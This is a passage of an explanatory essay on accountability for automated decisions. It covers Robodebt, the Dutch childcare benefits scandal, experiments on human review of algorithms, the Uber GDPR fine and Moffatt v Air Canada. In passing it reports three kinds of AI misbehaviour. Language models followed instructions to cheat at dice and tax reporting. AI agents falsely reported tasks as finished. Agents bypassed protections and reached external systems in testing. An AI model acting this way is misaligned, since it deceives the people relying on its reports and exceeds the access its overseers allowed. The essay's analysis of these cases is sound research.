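The worst harm came when officials at the tax service then reclaimed the entire benefit from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. The mother must pay the other €2,000 but can prove only €1,500. She has accounted for €11,500 of the €12,000, so under a proportionate rule she would keep the same fraction of the benefit and repay about €417. The tax service would reclaim all €10,000. If it found the same shortfall in five years' records, she would owe €50,000.

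Officials also labelled many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified as victims.

Some parents lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Courts placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later compared affected families with similar ones and found no clear sign that the scandal had made this more likely. Financial ruin is easier to trace to the tax service than a family's break-up, which may have several causes.

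The tax service received clear warnings in 2017. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the service, wrote a memo calling its conduct reprehensible and advising it to pay the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

*Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed many institutions. Parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud and passed a law with little room for exceptions. The social affairs ministry was responsible for the childcare rules while the finance ministry enforced them, so each could blame the other. Administrative judges had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until the highest administrative court abandoned it in October 2019. This was a case of the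 problem of many hands, though repeated warnings had given many of those involved a chance to stop.

### Who answered in the Netherlands

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and formed another government. The public prosecutor decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax service.

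Parents who qualify as victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more. The government had assessed nearly all the parents' cases by the start of 2026, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). Claims for additional losses are going slowly. Four in five parents take theirs to an independent foundation rather than the government's online service, which is about three times as fast. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September and would need to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target.

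Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo, is now the minister responsible for compensation. By October she faced thousands of formal objections and the budget was nearing €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss the 2027 target and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

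The courts are still deciding how far the state's liability extends. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother, as Blik op nieuws reports in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The tax service had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years, partly by withholding her other benefits, and the debts kept growing until the family was in serious financial distress.

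The state argued that it had wronged only the mother. The court agreed that the rules the state had broken exist to protect the parent who applies, not her children. But it found that the state had also broken a separate, unwritten duty of care, because the state could foresee what the reclaims would do to the family and had to take the children's interests into account. The court hasn't yet set an amount, and it stressed that the case is exceptional and doesn't make the state liable to every affected child. Eight days after the ruling, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

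### What automation contributed

In both Australia and the Netherlands, people chose a harsh or unlawful rule, and people with the power to change it ignored or hid the warnings. Both governments could have made their central mistake without a computer. An Australian officer could have divided A$26,000 by 26 on a pocket calculator and demanded A$5,850, and a Dutch official could have reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €500 by hand.

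Automation determined how many people Robodebt reached. If an officer needs four hours to investigate a mismatch properly, 20,000 cases a week would take 80,000 hours, or about 2,100 officers working on nothing else. The cost of officers' time had previously limited how many people the department could pursue and given it a reason to concentrate on the most suspicious cases. Once an accusation cost almost nothing to make, the department had little reason to check first whether it was likely to be true.

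The Robodebt policy is hard to separate completely from its technology. It was attractive as a budget measure because it was expected to recover money without paying officers to investigate. If officers had obtained payroll records for every case, the scheme would have been lawful, but it would have been slower, cost more and found fewer debts.

The Dutch model's effect is harder to assess. The number of victims doesn't measure it, because many came to the service's attention in other ways, such as the investigation in Eindhoven. But the model did direct checks towards parents without Dutch nationality, which was wrong in itself and exposed them more often to the all-or-nothing rule. Under a proportionate rule, a parent picked unfairly would have faced some trouble and perhaps lost a few hundred euros.

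### What the two cases can show about AI

Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It didn't learn, and it did what its designers intended, so it can't support Matthias's argument about learning machines, which depends on behaviour nobody could have predicted. Government lawyers had identified the problem with averaging before the first letter went out.

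The scheme's faults also differed from those of a system that retrains itself. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission called the scheme extremely rigid because its coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

Anyone who can do long division could have understood how Robodebt worked, yet it ran for more than four years. Publishing the algorithm would have helped recipients challenge it, and the royal commission recommended that governments publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. But the people in charge already had an explanation of the system, and a more explainable AI system doesn't protect an organisation against officials who conceal legal advice.

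The government's failure to stop a scheme as simple as Robodebt isn't evidence that it would have no hope of stopping an opaque one, though that may be true. A current language model with access to the woman's benefit history and payroll dates might detect that her wages stopped just before her claim began and drop the case, but it might also write a more persuasive letter accusing her of fraud.

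The Dutch model is closer to today's systems, since it learned from examples and gave officials a score without reasons. But its most notorious feature, the use of nationality as an input, was somebody's choice rather than something the model learned.

Two scandals can't show how often automation does harm. Systems that work well don't lead to public inquiries, and neither do most failures in private companies. Disputes such as those over Uber's deactivation of drivers have gone to court instead.

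### Were identifiable people responsible throughout?

Many people conclude that the machines are a distraction. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, she says the failure lay in people's judgement about what a machine could do. On this view, there was never a responsibility gap. Identifiable people designed the scheme, hid the legal advice and kept it going, and the system for making them explain themselves failed.

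The evidence supports most of this. The Australian inquiries named the people, the meetings and the documents, and the Dutch committee found the warnings and who had received them. The anti-corruption body applied a narrow test, so its finding that four people were not corrupt doesn't show that they did their jobs properly or that they owe nobody an explanation.

If the problem is accountability, the remedies are not specific to software. A government should protect officials who give unwelcome advice, publish tribunal decisions and give ombudsmen the power to obtain documents. Terry Carney, a professor of social security law, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

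The officials in these findings answered for the scheme, but a recipient also wanted an answer about her own case. The finding that Withnell and Wilson had misled others in government came almost eleven years after Robodebt's launch. Nobody had ever concluded that the woman with 13 fortnights of wages was working in the months when she claimed benefit, so neither official could have told her the reason for thinking so.

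## Does keeping a person involved give someone who can answer?

Organisations that automate decisions often promise to keep a person involved. In practice there are usually two. One instructs the system, as the director of the invented benefits agency does when she sets its targets, and the other reviews its output. A claimant who wants to know why the agency refused her could ask either of them. Whether she gets an answer depends on what they actually decided, which may be less than their job titles suggest.

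### The person who instructs the system

A manager who wants a hundred officers to refuse more claims has to tell them how, and some may object. With a machine, she may only need to set a target. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating this way makes people less honest.

In their first experiment, 597 Americans each watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number reported, so a false report could earn them more. One group reported the rolls themselves. In the other three groups, a machine did the reporting, and each group instructed it in a different way.

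| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honest reports |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A machine, learning from the participant's choice of three sets of examples (honest, partly dishonest, always six) | about 50% |
| A machine, following a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

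In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty varied in almost the same way.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to enter something like "if the die shows one, report six". With the dial, she can set profit as the goal, and the machine will misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating, because they can still see themselves as honest.

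The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose the middle setting may have meant it as a compromise, not a request to lie. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Vague instructions therefore do seem to make a difference, but the gap between 75% and 15% is a poor measure of how much. Participants could also earn at most 60 cents, and cheating at dice had no obvious victim.

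Something similar could happen at the agency even if nobody is dishonest. If the director had to write the rule "refuse anyone who can walk 200 metres on the day of the assessment, however ill they are on other days", she would see what she was ordering, and others could ask her to justify it. If she instead tells the system to cut spending by 5%, it may reach the target by refusing people with variable conditions, and she can truthfully say she never ordered that. She can give her reasons for the target, but a claimant with multiple sclerosis is asking why people with variable conditions are refused, which the director never considered.

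Officers can also refuse to carry out an instruction. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for another person and once for a language model. They asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the person. But in the dice task and a second task about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

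Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of each instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on most of the models. An organisation that relies on such bans must foresee each wrong it wants to prevent. A director with a hundred officers needs less foresight, because any of them may notice a wrong she overlooked. Objecting doesn't always work, as the compliance officer Colleen Taylor found with Robodebt.

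### The person who checks the output

A reviewer could take over the objecting officer's role if she recognised and rejected bad recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals do this. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up numbers. They also received a sum of money, tripled it in an imaginary project and chose how much to give back to the lender.

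The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well, based on personal details. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the summer of 2023 to pick one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had added up more numbers or paid back more money. A third had no model, a third saw a fair model's recommendations, and a third saw a generic model's recommendations. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

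The professionals followed the discriminatory recommendations as readily as the fair ones. They had favoured women and Germans when they decided without a model. Their preference for women disappeared with a fair model, though their preference for Germans remained. They discriminated against women and Italians when they used a generic model. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

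Yet these reviewers did not defer to the models. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following their model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (undue trust in it).

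It may seem odd that people who ignored so much of the advice still took on its bias. But a slight push in the same direction on every choice is enough to tilt the total, and disagreeing often doesn't help unless the disagreements fall on the mistakes. Suppose the agency's reviewers overturn one decision in twenty but can't tell which ones are wrong. They will correct 100 of the system's 2,000 errors and spoil 2,400 of its 48,000 correct decisions:

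errors after review = 2,000 − 100 + 2,400 = 4,300

An agency that pointed to its 2,500 overturned decisions as proof of careful review would have more than doubled its errors.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They complained that they rarely learn whether a decision turned out well, and they wanted clearer advice on when to override a machine. The experiment was artificial in some ways, since the professionals saw only six details about each applicant and couldn't ask them anything. But the professionals had a clear warning about the model's bias, which many real reviewers don't get.

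Other experiments have found automation bias. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Perhaps people trust a machine more to rate an ambiguous scan than to judge a person. The professionals in Gaudeul's interviews thought they could judge people better themselves.

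Either tendency can harm a claimant, but a reviewer who rejected the system's recommendation had some reason for doing so, even if it was a bad one, and the claimant can dispute it. A reviewer who accepted the recommendation only because the system made it can give the claimant no other reason.

### Who takes the blame

The reviewer may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

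One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish criticises commentators for concentrating on those mistakes and paying less attention to a design that left people with little to do for hours and then required them to take over in an emergency.

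If the agency's five clerks confirm its system's output, each signs about 400 of the 2,000 wrong decisions. None of the clerks designed the form, which has no space to describe bad days, and none can change it. But the claimant sees the clerk's name on the letter and has never heard of the analyst who copied the form.

Experiments on blame suggest this worry is reasonable. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge imagined accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of it. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

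*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) studied people who delegate a task. Participants first did a logic task, then chose whether a third person's pay would depend on their own performance or an agent's. For some participants the agent was another person in the room, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. Participants saw a chart of these mistakes, so they had no reason to think the machine was more or less competent than a person. When the third person lost out, participants who had delegated to the machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to a person.

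If both findings hold for public agencies, automation moves blame away from the director who chose the system and towards the clerk who works with it. But neither experiment tested a director and a clerk together, and people who judge a short scenario in a laboratory know much less than a tribunal that has the agency's emails.

Some reviewers do deserve part of the blame. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the risk score didn't require officials to reclaim a family's whole benefit. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could have found out and what she had the power to change. A clerk deserves some of the blame if she notices that the system refuses nearly everyone with multiple sclerosis, could hold back the refusal letters, and sends them anyway.

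### Review as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably catch a system's errors or know when to override it. The policies still let governments use controversial systems as long as a person oversees them. The requirement therefore reassures the public about systems that may be unfit for use and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to frontline staff.

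Baum, Kiener and colleagues share part of this worry in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They cite research by Faas and colleagues on how keeping a person involved can lend legitimacy to decisions that nobody really controlled.

Whether Green is right depends partly on what an agency would do without the requirement. If it would give up a bad system, the requirement does harm by making the system acceptable. If it would run the same system with no reviewers at all, even weak review might save a few claimants. Green wants an agency, before it puts a system into use, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to object. The director of the invented agency would have to show that her five reviewers find the system's mistakes, not just announce that they will check it.

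### The conditions for meaningful review

Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence concerns review done badly. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO set out what a reviewer needs if her involvement is to count as meaningful. She should:

- assess the decision at a point where her view can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
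- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets customers' credit limits, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO doesn't count this as meaningful involvement. It also warns that when a system builds a complex profile of someone, reviewers may find the result hard to explain or challenge.

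The guidance isn't final. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to Inside Privacy, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had earlier addressed reviewers' reluctance to contradict their employers. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. It also wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system's output and can't show that they have genuinely assessed it.

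These conditions address only part of Green's criticism. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had full authority to choose either applicant. They saw the data, the weight the model gave to each detail and a warning about discrimination, and they still reproduced the model's bias. A reviewer could meet most of the ICO's conditions and still correct few errors. An agency can test its reviewers by mixing into their work 200 claims that an expert panel has already decided and that the system got wrong. If the reviewers correct 150 of them, their review is very useful, but if they correct only ten, the agency shouldn't tell claimants that a person has checked the decision.

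### What the ICO found in recruitment

Alongside its draft guidance, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how employers use automated tools to choose among job applicants. It relies on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It wasn't an audit, and the ICO didn't study what happened to the applicants. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more confident about their practices than most.

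Even so, most of these employers had misjudged their own systems. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look properly at applicants with low scores. In one case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject each applicant.

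A single hiring process can therefore support a manager's decisions about the applicants it selects and reject the others automatically. A manager has weighed the successful applicant's answers and could discuss them with her. The rejected applicant is more likely to want an explanation, but nobody has read enough of her application to give one. The ICO also quotes an industry survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automate rejections entirely.

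The managers' behaviour is easy to understand. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At ten minutes per application, a manager would need 1,667 hours to review them all, roughly a full working year. The company uses the tool to avoid that work, so telling managers to review everyone would use up much of the time it hoped to save. The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every applicant, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards that the law then requires.

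### Under ten minutes a claim

The ICO's five conditions don't include a minimum amount of time, but time limits how far a reviewer can meet them. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its clerks with five properly trained reviewers, each of whom works 1,600 hours a year and does nothing but review claims:

time available = 5 × 1,600 = 8,000 hours

time per claim = 8,000 × 60 ÷ 50,000 = 9.6 minutes

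When a hundred officers each decided 500 claims, they had 3.2 hours for each one. A reviewer has under ten minutes to open the file, read the medical report, look at the system's recommendation, decide and record her reasons. She might manage this for a simple claim, but she has no time to telephone the claimant or write to a doctor. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the agency needs 23 or 24 reviewers. If a review takes as long as the original decision, the agency needs a hundred reviewers, as many as the officers it had before.

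More time alone wouldn't solve the agency's problem either. A reviewer who studies the form for an hour will still read only that the claimant walked 200 metres at the assessment, and will probably agree with the system. To correct the error, she needs information that the system didn't have.

The five reviewers could do much better if the agency knew where its system was weak. About 2,500 claimants have variable conditions, and the reviewers could identify most of them from the diagnosis. Half-hour calls to all 2,500 would take 1,250 hours, leaving 6,750 hours for the other 47,500 claims. That is about eight and a half minutes per claim, only a minute less than before. In the invented case, where all 2,000 errors fall on people with variable conditions, the calls could prevent most of them. Each of these claimants would also have a reviewer who had heard her account and could explain the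 reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

*AI Adoption Research*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 84% of businesses using AI check its outputs, but this finding offers limited reassurance. Interviewers surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025, asking each for the person responsible for technology. That person probably knows whether the firm has a review stage, but may not know how long reviewers spend on each case or how often they change anything.

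Only 2% of the businesses reported no oversight at all. The agency would be in the 84% whether its five reviewers telephoned claimants or confirmed refusals without opening the files. The ICO points out that many of the businesses also use AI for work that doesn't involve decisions about people. The recruitment report covers a small, self-selected group of employers, but it is better evidence on whether review is meaningful because the ICO asked how managers used the scores, not just whether they looked at them.

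### Deciding the terms in advance

Reviewing each decision becomes even harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader wouldn't notice this pattern by checking one refusal at a time, and if she approved every message herself, she would have no use for the agent.

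Baum and colleagues propose that the person who deploys an agent should do much of the oversight before the agent acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda.

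The director of the benefits agency could do something similar. Her agenda might define the system's purpose as paying everyone who qualifies, and forbid it to refuse a claim based on a single day's assessment if the claimant's condition varies. It might also require the system to allow for the possibility that a claimant who doesn't reply is too ill to write. The system would pass every claim involving a variable condition to a reviewer, and stop sending letters if refusals for any one diagnosis rose by a tenth in a month.

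Such an agenda is closer to the explicit rules in Köbis and colleagues' experiment than to the dial, because the director has to write down what she wants and other people can read it. But a quarter of the participants who wrote explicit rules still cheated, so someone else at the agency should read the agenda before the system goes into use.

The agenda also gives the director something to answer for. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, which doesn't depend on fault. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the director has to explain whether her instructions were adequate and whether she checked the results often enough. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. If her instructions were sound and the system didn't follow them, the developer has to answer. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made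 by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the regulator has taken a related position on data protection, under which companies remain responsible even if their AI acts autonomously.

Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda can produce neat documents and regular inspections that change nothing. They think their requirements make this easier to detect but can't rule it out. They also accept that current systems may not meet those requirements. One study they cite found 11 ways in which AI agents failed in live tests, including reporting a task as finished when it wasn't. They conclude that an organisation should wait to use a high-risk agent if it can't make the agent follow its agenda or can't inspect what the agent has done. Green similarly wants agencies to give up systems that nobody can oversee.

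Their account covers one person supervising her own agents, and they leave institutions for later work. In an agency, the director who wrote the agenda may move to another department before the first claimant complains. Her successor can read the rule about variable conditions but will have to guess the reasons for it unless the agenda records them.

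## Whom does the law hold to account?

The law deals mostly with organisations, because an agency and the company that built its system remain after the agency's directors leave. It can forbid organisations to let software make certain decisions, treat what the software does as their own act, make them pay for harm even if no one proves they were careless, or place duties on the supplier as well as the user.

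### Restricting automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

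In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and their ratings from passengers, and it suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Two of the grounds for suspicion were taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The authority found that low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

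Uber was allowed to score its drivers and suspend dishonest ones. In the Dutch regulator's view, it broke the law because nobody reviewed drivers' cases before they lost their income. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

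The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which filed a collective complaint in France in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. A driver could hardly have investigated Uber's software alone, but even with two regulators working on the case, the drivers waited six years for a ruling on the suspensions.

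Uber disputes both the findings and the amount. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to object. It also says the fine is disproportionate because few drivers lost their accounts, including only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, says there is no final court decision yet. Uber may well end up paying less, since a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

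The figure of 126 covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, and the authority hasn't published a count of its own. But the number of drivers wouldn't explain the fine anyway, because the authority calculated it from Uber's turnover. The maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover:

maximum fine = 0.04 × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion

Uber's fine is about 46% of that. A fine this large can deter a company that would barely notice the cost of repaying a few hundred drivers, but the drivers get none of it. They need a separate claim to recover their lost earnings, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action.

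The authority found that there was no reviewer at all, so this was also an easy case. In its draft guidance from March 2025, the authority says that a rubber stamp doesn't count as human intervention. An investigator applying that to the invented benefits agency would have to find out what each of its five clerks did with the files, and the agency would have a strong incentive to describe their work favorably.

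### The UK's move from prohibition to permission

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has now replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The ICO has described the reform as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026).

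| | EU, Article 22 | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant automated decisions in general | Only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Allowed, with safeguards |
| The same decisions when they use health data | One of those exceptions, plus either explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or law that supports the decision |
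| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision | The same three, and information about the decision |

(The EU also requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions, but in other articles of the GDPR.)

The biggest practical difference between the UK and EU rules is when a person gets involved. Under the UK rules, a ride-hailing company can let software suspend a driver and offer him a human review afterwards. If he usually earns £150 a day and the reviewer takes six working days to restore his account, the mistake costs him £900. A driver who doesn't know he can object, or gives up, stays suspended. Under the EU rule, a person must review the suspension before it takes effect, unless an exception applies.

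The UK approach has some merit. A strict rule against automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to hire people who click "confirm" and call the result a human decision. If the law allows automated decisions, an employer loses less by admitting that its software rejects applicants, and the applicants gain a right to challenge the decision. This works only if organisations admit that their decisions are automated. The employers in the ICO's recruitment report mostly believed they were using decision support, so they would have seen no need to offer the safeguards.

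The reform changes less for the benefits agency than for a lender, because medical reports are health data. The agency couldn't easily rely on consent, since a claimant who needs the money to live on is not really free to refuse. It would have to show that the decision serves a substantial public interest and that a law requires or authorises it. The second may be easy for a public body whose statutory job is to decide claims. In practice, the agency might only have to argue the public interest, which it would do by pointing to shorter waiting times and lower costs.

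The Act also lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves them. The minister could protect claimants, for example by setting a minimum time for each review, but could also declare that clerks who confirm forty outputs a day are meaningfully involved. The agency's 50,000 decisions would then stop counting as automated, and its claimants would lose all four safeguards even though the agency had changed nothing.

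The EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The new text would have expressly allowed a company to rely on automation alone even where a human could have decided. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The Council settled its position on the wider package in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

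### Treating the machine's act as its user's

Restrictions on automated decisions don't cover a machine that gives bad advice, sends a message or signs a contract. In those cases, courts and legislatures can treat the machine's actions as those of whoever was using it.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and it refused to refund him.

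Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

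Moffatt still had to prove fault. His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him wrong information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

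California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the crudest way of shifting blame to the AI.

The law still allows other defences. Suppose a warehouse robot that keeps learning injures a visitor. The warehouse's owner can't argue that the robot did it by itself, but he can present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that somebody else was more at fault. If the visitor has to prove negligence, foreseeability may decide the case. So AB 316 does not close the gap that Matthias described. A defendant with a good version of Matthias's argument can still use it, as long as he bases it on what people could have known rather than on the robot's autonomy.

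British regulators have taken the same position on data protection. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said on 8 October 2026 that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, concludes that when a business lets an agent send emails and update customer records, responsibility lies with the business and mostly not with the company that built the agent.

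What the law requires of them is less settled. The ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems during testing. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that it has not found anyone in breach. He adds that the ICO acknowledged that current ways of training general-purpose models make it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the law's limits with the government. Heaton's example of an open problem is how to remove someone's details from a model that has already learned from them. A rule that autonomy is no excuse settles who must comply, but nobody yet knows how to comply in a case like that.

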